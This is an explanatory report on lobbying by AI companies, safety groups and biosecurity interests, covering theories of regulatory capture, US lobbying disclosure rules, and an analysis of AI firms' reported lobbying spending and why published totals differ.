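# Lobbying and Industry Influence on AI Safety and Biosecurity Policy

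## What lobbying is and how it could change a rule

Lobbying is direct contact with public officials to influence a law, rule or other government decision, along with the research, drafting and planning that support that contact. The people who lobby on artificial intelligence (AI) and biosecurity (preventing accidental or deliberate harm from dangerous biological agents) include staff of AI companies, sellers of synthetic DNA, university administrators, microbiologists and campaigners who fear a catastrophe. They disagree about which risks are real and who should bear the cost of reducing them. Most of the evidence on how they work comes from the United States, where the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires lobbyists to register and to report their spending and issues every quarter.

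The number of organisations lobbying the US government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, TIME reported in April 2024, using data from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political money. Part of that rise probably came from organisations that were already lobbying on other subjects. OpenSecrets counted forms that contained the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and two congressional staffers told TIME that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that the lobbyists had started to bring up AI.

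### Terms

Advocacy is broader than lobbying. It includes reports, petitions, press work and anything else people do in public to promote a policy. An advocacy group is a non-profit that campaigns this way, and it may also register to lobby. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, first filed lobbying disclosures in 2023.

Election spending aims to affect who wins office, while lobbying is directed at people already in office. In the United States, much election spending passes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in December 2023 that his firm would support any candidate who opposed regulation that would stifle innovation.

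A trade association is a group that companies in an industry fund to represent them jointly. BSA The Software Alliance lobbies on AI for software companies. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium does similar work for companies that make DNA to order.

In an astroturf campaign, an interested party organises and pays for activity that it disguises as a spontaneous movement of citizens. For example, an AI developer might hire consultants to send a legislature thousands of letters in the names of shopkeepers who had never heard of the bill. Form letters from members of a genuine group are not astroturf, but they can look identical, so an outsider usually has to find out who paid for a campaign before calling it astroturf.

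The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the organisations with a stake in its decisions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined the AI developer Anthropic in 2025. In the same year, the venture investor David Sacks became the White House adviser on AI. Such a move gives an employer knowledge of how an office works and whom to call, but neither of these moves proves that anyone acted improperly.

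Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or lawmaker serves the regulated industry instead of the public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) recounts an alleged example from Yew and Judge, who argue that AI companies' technical claims about safety have steered oversight toward voluntary standards that suit those companies.

### Who wants what

AI developers want freedom to build and sell, and predictable rules, but their positions otherwise differ. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Developers that publish their models' weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter a model) also worry that they cannot guarantee some safeguards once the weights are out. Chip makers, especially Nvidia,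 resist export controls because they want to sell abroad.

Venture investors own stakes in many small companies and tend to oppose requirements that a start-up would struggle to meet. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as part of a coalition that also includes academics and members of Congress who have no such investments.

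Safety groups want binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. Much of their money comes from philanthropists. The largest source is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Trade unions and civil rights groups also lobby on AI, mostly over jobs and discrimination.

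In biosecurity, companies that sell DNA want customers to trust their product and want to avoid rules that burden them but not cheaper competitors. Scientific societies such as the American Society for Microbiology want narrow definitions, so that controls on a few dangerous experiments do not stop routine work. Universities share that aim and also care about research grants and the cost of compliance. (They also lobby on AI, as MIT and Yale both reported doing in 2023.) Critics of pathogen research, including scientists in the group Biosafety Now, by contrast want an independent body to restrict experiments that could start a pandemic.

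The main rules in dispute are these:

- **Preemption:** whether a federal law or order should override state laws on AI.
- **Duties on large developers:** whether they must write safety plans, run tests and report incidents.
- **Licensing:** whether a company needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model.
- **Liability:** who pays when somebody uses a model to do harm.
- **Open weights:** whether developers may publish the weights of the most capable models.
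- **Export controls:** which AI chips US companies may sell abroad, especially to China.
- **Synthesis screening:** whether sellers of made-to-order DNA or RNA must check sequences and customers.
- **Gain-of-function research:** which experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous governments should fund, review or ban.
- **Publication:** whether scientists may print methods that could help someone make a weapon.

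### Lobbying as exchange

The oldest of the modern theories treats regulation as something an industry gets in exchange for political support. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler reasoned that a political party needs votes and resources, and that an industry can supply both through contributions, fund-raising, party workers and campaigns to rally supporters or disperse opponents. In return, the industry may seek cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected cash to be the least attractive of these in most cases because every newcomer to the industry would claim a share of it, a problem that limits on new competitors avoid.

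Voters put up with this because each policy costs them too little to be worth finding out about. Stigler's best evidence concerned weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s. States set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls (and so had less to fear from trucks), and where the roads were better. Those three factors accounted for about half the variation in four-wheel truck limits across 48 states. In his other test, which covered eleven occupations, he used each occupation's size and concentration in cities to predict when states began to license it, but over half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant.

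So the famous claim in Stigler's article that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" went further than the data supported. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists this overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now treat the article as its source.

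Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, turned exchange into a formal model of trade policy. Interest groups bid for protection with campaign support, and politicians care about both the contributions and the welfare of voters. In its simplest form a politician maximises

G = C + aW

where C is total contributions, W is the public's welfare and a is the weight on welfare. Suppose an exemption would bring an AI developer $100 million and leave the country as a whole $300 million worse off. The developer has to offer at least a × $300 million. If a is 0.2, the price is $60 million and the deal is worth making; if a is 1, the price is three times the gain and there is no deal. In US trade data for 1983 the pattern of protection broadly fits the model, but the estimated weight on welfare is many times the weight on contributions. If that carries over to AI (a big if), an outright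 purchase should be rare except where the public loses very little.

If the exchange theory is right, money should go to politicians who can deliver what donors want but might otherwise refuse. Politicians should change their positions after they are paid, rules should take the form of barriers to entry, and groups with nothing to offer should get no hearing. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) collected evidence against most of these predictions. Political action committees (PACs), through which interest groups give to candidates, contribute most to legislators who already agree with them. The median contribution is well under $1,000. One careful study of farm votes implied that farm PACs had "bought" votes by raising their contributions by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 during the debate on the 1990 bill. Legislators also regularly invite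 think tanks and public interest groups that have no PAC.

### Lobbying as a subsidy to allies

Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their goals, rather than try to change minds. Legislators care about many issues and have few staff, so a lobbyist who knows one issue well can provide policy analysis, political intelligence (who will vote how, what the other side is planning) and labour, such as drafting an amendment or a speech. This help lets legislators do more of what they already wanted to do.

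Their model comes from consumer theory. The legislator has a limited budget of effort to divide between the lobbyist's issue and everything else, and lobbying expands that budget without changing the legislator's preferences. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a month and gives 20 of them to AI. If a lobbyist's help saves it 10 hours and it keeps its priorities in proportion, 2 of those hours go to AI and 8 to other business. An office that already gives AI 60 hours would put 6 of the 10 into AI. The lobbyist should therefore go to the strongest allies first, because weak allies would use more of the saved time on other issues.

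Hall and Deardorff thought lobbying was more like a matching grant than a gift, because a legislator has to put in her own time to benefit from the help. A draft amendment, for example, is useless until someone on her staff works through it, finds co-sponsors and gets it onto the floor.

This theory's predictions differ sharply from those of the exchange theory. Lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those with power over the agenda, such as committee chairs. They will leave opponents alone and seldom approach undecided legislators. Lobbying will make allies work harder but may not change any votes. Groups without money to spend on elections will get access if their help is good. That last prediction matters for AI safety groups, several of which were official sponsors of SB 1047, a role in which California groups help to draft and promote a bill. If the theory is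 right, a researcher who compares contributions with votes could find no effect even where lobbying had a large one, because lobbying would have affected how bills were drafted, when they were scheduled and which ones never came up.

However, lobbyists' tendency to approach allies is weaker evidence than it looks. Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, objects that inferences from whether firms lobby apparent allies or opponents are highly ambiguous. A politician may look like an ally because of an earlier bargain. Hall and Deardorff themselves presented their subsidy theory as a complement to exchange and persuasion, which they expected to occur under less common conditions.

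### Control of information

Agencies that write rules face a different pressure, which Wagner (2010) named information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. Information capture is the use of excessive information, and the cost of dealing with it, to gain control over a rule. US law requires an agency to consider the comments it receives on a proposed rule but sets few limits on their length or technical detail. A well-funded company can send letters, data, legal arguments, follow-up memoranda and, after the rule comes out, petitions to reconsider it. Agency staff fall behind, and groups with less money drop out because they cannot afford to read the file. The agency ends up negotiating with whoever remains.

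This can happen without anyone being corrupt or even persuaded. Wagner argued that it can occur even when officials are determined to resist, and when the dominant party has no plan to overwhelm anyone. It is most likely when a rule is technical and its benefits are spread thinly over the public. In that setting, fewer parties should participate as the details multiply, and the final text should shift toward the interests of those with the resources to keep participating.

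Because companies hold so much of the technical knowledge about AI, AI rules seem a good place to look for information capture. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

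The word "alone" matters there because they counted only citations, which are one kind of information, and left out appended reports. Such a corpus also doesn't capture the telephone calls, meetings before a proposal appears and petitions afterwards that Wagner describes. The result is still evidence against the simple view that companies overwhelm regulators with citations.

Industry can also influence information earlier, in the research itself. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They compare demands for more evidence before AI regulation with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They also report that five of the seventeen signatories of an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had industry affiliations not disclosed in the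 article.

The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not settle whether the evidence for a given rule is good enough. A tobacco company's bad faith in 1965 is weak evidence about an AI researcher's argument today. Casper and colleagues are themselves promoting rules that force companies to produce evidence. Funders of safety research also influence which risks get studied, so readers should question their money as they would industry money.

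### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and industry representatives sometimes feared he would get costly rules abolished. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because legal sellers had to close for the day. Regulators were also content with the laws because a blanket closing is easy to enforce.

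The theory holds, in part, that the rules that pass and last have both a public moral case and a commercial interest willing to pay for the campaign. It also concerns the form rules take. Regulators prefer simple, uniform requirements that limit their own chance of error, and incumbents prefer requirements that burden rivals more than themselves. One of Yandle's examples was a rule requiring petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a limit for the whole plant would have achieved the same control at much lower cost.

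Synthesis screening fits Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern fairly well. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium already screen orders voluntarily and bear the cost. A legal mandate would please people who worry about pandemics and impose that cost on sellers who don't screen. It may still be a good rule. Yandle's theory explains who supports a regulation, and some supporters' financial interest doesn't make the others' safety concerns wrong.

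Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both asked Congress to regulate AI, and Brad Smith of Microsoft called for a federal licensing regime. Critics see these requests as self-interested. They argue that a licence is the entry barrier that Stigler expected every politically strong industry to seek, and that compliance has a large fixed cost, which a company with billions in revenue can absorb but a start-up cannot. They also say that rules on monitoring users would fall hardest on open-weight developers, who often cannot see what people do with their models, and that talk of catastrophe makes the product sound powerful.

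Defenders of these companies reply that the people who ask for rules may believe what they say, and that a rule can serve both a company and the public. A developer that wants to spend money on safety is at a disadvantage against one that does not, so it has an honest reason to want a rule that binds them both. Some bills also don't fit the charge that large companies want rules that burden smaller rivals. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly every start-up and applied to the large companies that were supposed to benefit. Critics answered that training costs change and that duties on a large model also affect those who build on it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) raises a related worry, that a threshold fixed at today's frontier will in time reach much smaller companies.

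Staffers and others familiar with the meetings told TIME in 2024 that companies which welcomed regulation in public tended to push for permissive or voluntary rules in private. This casts doubt on the companies' sincerity, but also on the bootlegger story, because a company that wanted a strict licence to keep rivals out would have pressed for it hardest in private. A simpler kind of self-interest, in which companies get credit for responsibility while giving up little, fits the accounts better. The accounts are anonymous and now more than two years old, and TIME also quoted a Washington adviser, Divyansh Kaushik, who thought that most company lobbying aimed at sensible policy.

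The company's positions on particular clauses would be better evidence. The bootlegger reading would be hard to sustain if the company supported provisions that cost it more than they cost its rivals, accepted exemptions for small entrants, and kept its position when its own place in the market changed.

### What a campaign is worth

All four theories leave room for a simple calculation:

expected gain = change in probability × value at stake

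Suppose a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to an industry, and a $5 million campaign raises its chance of passing by one percentage point. The expected gain is 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million, twice the campaign's cost. The campaign would break even at half a percentage point. A rule's value could come from legal protection. Ball proposes letting AI developers submit to certification by private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A developer that expected large damages would pay a lot for a slightly better chance of that protection. Delaying a rule can also be valuable. If a rule would cost a company $200 million a year, a 10 percent chance of delaying it by one year is worth $20 million.

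Effects of this size are nearly impossible to detect. To distinguish a 51 percent passage rate from a 50 percent one by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 39,000 bills with the lobbying and as many without. Legislatures have passed only a handful of major AI laws. A campaign can therefore be an excellent investment even if its effect can't be detected, and a null result in a small sample is weak evidence about whether the money was well spent.

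Heavy spending also does not prove that lobbying works. Companies guess how much their lobbying will change the probability of an outcome, and they may guess wrong. Two opposing sides may each spend $5 million and offset each other, leaving the rule as it would have been without lobbying, even though either side would have lost if only the other had lobbied.

The same calculation explains who lobbies. If ten equal companies share the $1 billion, one percentage point is worth $1 million to each, and none of them will pay $5 million alone. Through a trade association, each pays $500,000, which is less than its expected gain. If the $1 billion comes from some 340 million Americans, each loses about $3, and the campaign costs each of them 3 cents in expectation, so hardly any of them will write to Congress about it.

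Safety funders can do the same calculation with harm avoided in place of profit. If they value a catastrophe at $10 trillion and a rule would cut its probability by one in 10,000, the rule is worth $1 billion, and raising its chance of passing by one percentage point is again worth $10 million. But the one in 10,000 is a guess, and a tenfold error in it changes the answer tenfold, whereas a company knows roughly what an exemption would save it. The result for a safety funder or a critic of pathogen research therefore depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the risk estimate.

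### Access, agreement and causation

People who write about lobbying often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that a group had access to officials, who met it, took its calls or read its comments. The second is that the final rule matches what the group asked for. The third is that the group caused the outcome, meaning the rule would have been different without its efforts. Each claim needs its own evidence, and access or agreement is much easier to prove than causation.

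Calendars and disclosure forms can show that a lobbyist had access to an official. But Hall and Deardorff argue that access goes mainly to people who already agree with the official, so frequent meetings may reflect existing agreement. An agency's visible response to comments may also be weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

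Comparing documents can show that a decision matched what a company wanted, but not whether the company influenced it. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom of California to reject SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence for the harms it addressed. Newsom vetoed it and wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". OpenAI and several investors had also opposed the bill. They may have persuaded him, but he may equally have held that view from the start, listened to the members of Congress, or worried about jobs in his state.

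Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies regulatory agencies, has argued, against much of the writing on capture, that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Groups sometimes ask only for what they expect to get, which makes them look powerful. It is just as easy to underestimate influence, because an industry that loses a vote may have had half of the bill removed beforehand, and a table of wins and losses will show only a defeat.

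Carpenter and David Moss set out a stricter definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Under this definition, regulation is captured only if it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The intent requirement excludes cases of Wagner's information capture that no one intended. Engstrom (2013) describes "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to think like the industry. The definition also seems to exclude this kind of capture when it results from shared schooling and careers, without any company trying to bring it about.

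Anyone who alleges capture has to define the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the definition from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and he treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. This standard is usable for a long-established agency, but not when the dispute is over whether to pass a statute at all, as most disputes about AI have been. In those cases, anyone alleging capture needs a separate argument that the public would have been better off with the rule that failed to pass, and evidence that it would have passed without the industry's involvement.

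## What disclosure records show about lobbying money

Access is the best-documented part of lobbying. In the United States, most of the records are LD-2 forms, which lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). Nearly all published figures for AI companies' lobbying spending in Washington come from these forms, and many of the errors in those figures come from misreading them.

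### How a filing works

A company does not have to register merely because its employees talk to Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who does paid work for a client, makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Research and planning count toward the 20 percent if the person intends them for use in a contact.

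A communication counts as a lobbying contact only if it reaches a covered official. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff and the political appointees who run agencies. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered. A company can therefore brief the career staff who write a technical standard as often as it likes without making a lobbying contact.

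Registration also depends on the amount of money involved. Since January 2025, an organisation with its own lobbyists has had to register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Suppose a start-up's policy director costs it $200,000 a year and spends a quarter of her time lobbying. Her lobbying costs $12,500 a quarter, so the start-up does not have to register if it has no other lobbying costs. If she spends 40 percent of her time lobbying, the cost rises to $20,000 and the start-up has 45 days to register.

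An organisation registered to lobby must report within 20 days of the end of every quarter, even if it did almost nothing. Nvidia (2026) filed its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 20 April, the last day allowed. It gave a single sum, $1,290,000, and five issue codes from a standard list: trade, energy, labour and antitrust, the computer industry, and defence. For each code, a filer describes the specific issues in free text and names the lobbyists and the parts of government they contacted. Under trade, Nvidia listed three bills on chips and remote access to them, the annual defence bill and the export control rules. Under energy, it wrote only "Issues related to artificial intelligence, quantum computing, and energy" and added that no specific legislation was pending.

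Under House guidance, a bill number alone is not enough, because the public should be able to learn the client's specific issue from the form. A phrase like Nvidia's on energy does not seem to meet that standard. The form is more useful for tracking moves from government into lobbying, since it must list any covered government post that a new lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. Nvidia named the same five people under every issue code, and four of them had held such posts, including a former chief counsel to Representative Zoe Lofgren.

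Filers estimate their spending in good faith and round it to the nearest $10,000. For sums under $5,000 they only tick a box. Rounding hardly matters for Nvidia, but a small charity that pays a lobbying firm $6,000 will appear to have paid $10,000.

Organisations with in-house lobbyists can choose among three accounting methods:

- **Method A** uses the LDA's own definition. It covers federal lobbying and leaves out the cost of advertising that urges citizens to contact their representatives.
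- **Method B** lets charities use a definition from the tax code.
- **Method C** lets businesses and trade associations use a different section of the tax code.

The tax definitions include state lobbying and appeals to the public, but they cover fewer executive branch officials than the LDA does. A filer that chooses Method B or C must use it for the whole calendar year and may not subtract the cost of state lobbying or public appeals. For example, a company might spend $1 million lobbying Congress, $300,000 lobbying states, $200,000 on advertisements asking people to call Congress, and $100,000 lobbying executive officials whom only the LDA covers. It would report $1.1 million under Method A and $1.5 million under Method C. OpenAI and Anthropic use Method A, while Nvidia uses Method C, so their totals are not strictly comparable.

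The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a sample of reports each year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of quarterly reports, and that about 2 percent of those reports were wrong by $10,000 or more. About 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' earlier government jobs. The law does not require GAO to look for organisations that never registered, or to test whether the reports cover all lobbying. Its findings are a good reason to trust the reported amounts, but they provide little information about how much lobbying goes unreported.

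### What the form leaves out

An LD-2 does not break down spending by issue or bill. Nvidia's $1.29 million covers export controls, quantum computing, workforce policy and everything else its lobbyists worked on that quarter, and nobody outside the company can tell how much went to each. The same is true of companies that work only on AI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company's filing for the second quarter of 2026 included military procurement, an Energy Department programme and AI in health care. That June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline and led to urgent negotiations. Money spent lobbying to get a product back on sale is reported in the same total as money spent lobbying on a safety rule.

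The form does not give the client's position either. Nvidia and Anthropic have both listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, though Nvidia resists export controls and Anthropic has argued publicly for strict ones. Some lobbying has no position to report. Craig Albright of BSA The Software Alliance said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that his group mainly educated members of Congress. Varun Krovi, then the lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, praised the same approach for building trust without asking anyone to back a bill.

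Much spending never appears on the disclosure form. In an example from the House guidance, a company hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. Under Method A, the company reports the cost of the plan but not the advertising fees. Grants to universities or think tanks count only if the work was intended for lobbying contacts at the time it was done, which is hard for an outsider to prove. Super PAC money appears in separate election filings.

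Strategic advice can also escape. Another of the guidance's examples has a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One of them makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, and the other spends 25 percent but makes no contacts. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm files nothing, however much the client pays. (If the client has lobbyists of its own and is registered, it still has to include the fee in its own total.)

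### What the AI companies report

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending about $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to the news site Infobae. Each figure was a record for the company. The table shows the amounts from the companies' own filings, in millions of dollars.

| Company | All of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | 2026 to September |
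|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 4.69 |
| Anthropic | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| OpenAI | about 3.0 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Total | about 11.0 | 3.87 | 4.42 | 5.79 | 14.08 |

Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from LegiList, which copies the federal database. OpenAI's 2025 total comes from Ithildin, an anonymous website that compiles public records, and should be checked against the original records. The second-quarter figures for both companies are calculated from the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

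Three years earlier these companies barely appeared in the records. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic spent $50,000 or more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, so its quarterly spending has since grown about fortyfold. OpenAI's own filings began in the next quarter, at $260,000. Nvidia reported $640,000 for 2024. Its registration as an employer of lobbyists took effect only in March 2025, so that figure probably consisted of fees to outside firms, and part of the later increase may be staff time that it did not previously have to report.

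The older technology companies still spend more. In the third quarter of 2023, Meta spent $5.1 million, Google $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million. Meta was again the top technology spender in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge, reports that Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021. Nvidia and Anthropic have only just reached that $2 million level. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spend slightly more than Meta alone spent in the third quarter of 2023.

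Filers can amend these figures. OpenAI has amended at least two reports, and Anthropic raised its total for the second quarter of 2025 from $910,000 to $920,000. LegiList shows both versions of Anthropic's report as separate rows, so adding up the 2025 column counts that quarter twice and gives $4.04 million instead of $3.13 million. Reports for the last quarter of 2026 are due on 20 January 2027.

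### Why published totals disagree

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reportedly put the three companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 at about $7.5 million, but their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method. That cannot explain it, because the amounts in the filings already reflect the method each company used. POGO's total must include something beyond those amounts.

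It probably counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice, by adding the firms' reports to Nvidia's own. When Nvidia hires a firm, the firm reports the fee as income and Nvidia includes it in its own expenses. The House guidance requires any organisation with in-house lobbyists to include these fees, whether or not the outside firm also files.

Nvidia's figures allow a test of this explanation. In its own filings, spending rose by 72 percent between the second and third quarters, from $1.25 million to $2.15 million. Infobae gives the rise as 53.5 percent, apparently from POGO's data. If POGO's figures contain a steady extra amount f each quarter, in millions of dollars, then

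(2.15 + f) / (1.25 + f) = 1.535

and f is about 0.43, or $430,000. Nvidia's own filings for the first three quarters come to $4.69 million. Three extra payments of $430,000 bring that to $5.98 million, and Infobae's figure for the same period is $6.04 million. The match is close enough to make double counting a convincing explanation in Nvidia's case.

It also explains why Nvidia has two totals for 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $4.9 million, and the news site NOTUS gives almost $5 million, while Infobae gives $6 million. Among Nvidia's outside lobbying firms, BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 from the company for the last quarter of 2025, and The Vogel Group (2025) reported $40,000 for the quarter before. Both firms reported contacts only with the House and Senate, so their fees belong in Nvidia's own total even under Method C, which has a shorter list of executive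 officials. These two reports account for only a small part of the $1.1 million difference. Bloomberg Government, which tracks payments to lobbying firms, described a music industry group's payments of just over $1 million in 2025 as "rivaling" Nvidia's, which would put Nvidia's payments close to that difference. The better figure for Nvidia's 2025 spending is $4.9 million.

Double counting can change which company ranks first. Infobae ranks Nvidia first among the three companies in 2026, but in the companies' own filings, Anthropic is ahead by almost $1 million.

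The explanation is plausible but incomplete for OpenAI and Anthropic. POGO reported that the three companies' combined spending rose 23 percent from the second quarter to the third, which implies about $6.1 million in the second. Their own filings for that quarter total $4.42 million. The gap was therefore about $1.7 million in both quarters, as one would expect if it consisted of fixed retainers for outside firms. Nvidia accounts for roughly $430,000 of it, which leaves almost $1.3 million a quarter for OpenAI's and Anthropic's outside firms. Older records suggest much lower fees. Anthropic had paid three outside firms a total of $1.02 million by late 2025, according to the tracking service Legis1, and Ithildin's figures imply that OpenAI paid outside firms about $1.9 million over 2023–2025. Either both companies hired many more lobbyists in 2026 or POGO's total includes something besides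 fees. Either way, $5.79 million is the safer number.

The Financial Times seems to have made the same mistake with OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), the newspaper put the company's spending for the first half of 2025 at $1.8 million, although OpenAI's filings come to $1.18 million. A year later, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had nearly doubled its first-half spending, to $2.22 million. That is a rise of 88 percent from the total in the filings, but only 23 percent from the newspaper's earlier figure.

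Adding a trade association's lobbying report to its members' reports also counts some money twice, because a registered company must include in its own total the part of its dues that the association spends on lobbying.

### Competing measures of "AI lobbying"

OpenSecrets' keyword count rose from 158 organisations in 2022 to 451 in 2023, but later figures appear to conflict. ABC News gave 460 organisations for 2023 and 462 for 2024, which suggests that growth had stopped. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, also using OpenSecrets data, reports 44 percent growth from 2023 to 2024 and 774 organisations in 2025. The discrepancy is probably because ABC News published its article before the November 2024 election, so its figure for that year could not have included the last quarter. The small difference between the two 2023 counts may come from late or amended reports.

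The keyword count is a good measure of how widely interest in AI has spread, but it doesn't measure how much effort each organisation puts into lobbying on AI. In 2023, Coca-Cola, Nike and the professional baseball league all mentioned AI, and each counted as much as OpenAI.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) measures money instead, and reports that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, including $37.2 million in the last quarter. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) calls the same sum "AI lobbying", which could be misread as everything companies spent. The sum appears to leave out the cost of in-house staff. On this measure, a songwriters' and publishers' society paid more than Anthropic, although Anthropic's total lobbying spending for the year was over $3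 million. The $130 million probably also includes work on other subjects, because a lobbying firm reports one sum per client each quarter, however many issues it worked on.

Disclosure forms don't record lobbying positions, so they can't show that all the money is on one side. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all of it is on the side of no regulation, but some of the biggest spenders in Bloomberg Government's data are music groups representing people who want limits on how AI companies use their work.

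Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists employed by Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. According to an OpenSecrets newsletter, OpenAI went from three lobbyists in 2023 to 18 in 2024. Such counts give everyone listed on a disclosure form equal weight, however little they worked for the client. The Vogel Group, for example, listed five people for the $40,000 that Nvidia paid it over three months, or $8,000 each, so none of them can have spent more than a small part of their time on Nvidia.

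### Upper and lower bounds

A company like Google lobbies on privacy, competition, tax and AI, and reports one sum for all of it, so any estimate of its AI lobbying spending has to be a range. The upper bound is the company's total minus fees to outside firms whose reports do not mention AI. The lower bound is the fees to outside firms whose reports mention only AI.

Suppose a company reports spending $3 million on lobbying in a quarter, including $100,000 paid to a firm that lobbied only on AI and $200,000 paid to firms that never mentioned AI. It then spent between $100,000 and $2.8 million on AI lobbying. If it had hired no AI-only firm, the lower bound would be practically zero, because its own staff might have raised AI in just a single call.

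There is no basis for narrowing the range by dividing the total by the number of issues on the form, since one line may describe a ten-minute call and the next three months of work. The ranges also become very wide when researchers add up many companies. Truthout reports that health, finance, insurance and real estate organisations that mentioned AI spent $503 million on lobbying in 2025. That is a valid upper bound for their AI lobbying, but most of the money probably went to older concerns such as Medicare payments and banking rules.

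The bounds on spending for AI *safety* lobbying are even wider. The three AI companies' $5.79 million is a reasonable upper limit on their reported spending to influence safety rules in the third quarter of 2026. The lower limit is close to zero, even though OpenAI listed AI safety oversight among its lobbying issues.

### Brussels and California

Companies in the European Union's Transparency Register update their entries once a year and give their lobbying costs as a range, so the register cannot show a rise from one quarter to the next. They also report the number of people involved as full-time equivalents, which avoids the problem with American headcounts. Groups that do not represent commercial interests report their whole budget and main funders instead of lobbying costs, so nobody can use the register to compare what an AI company and a safety charity spend on lobbying.

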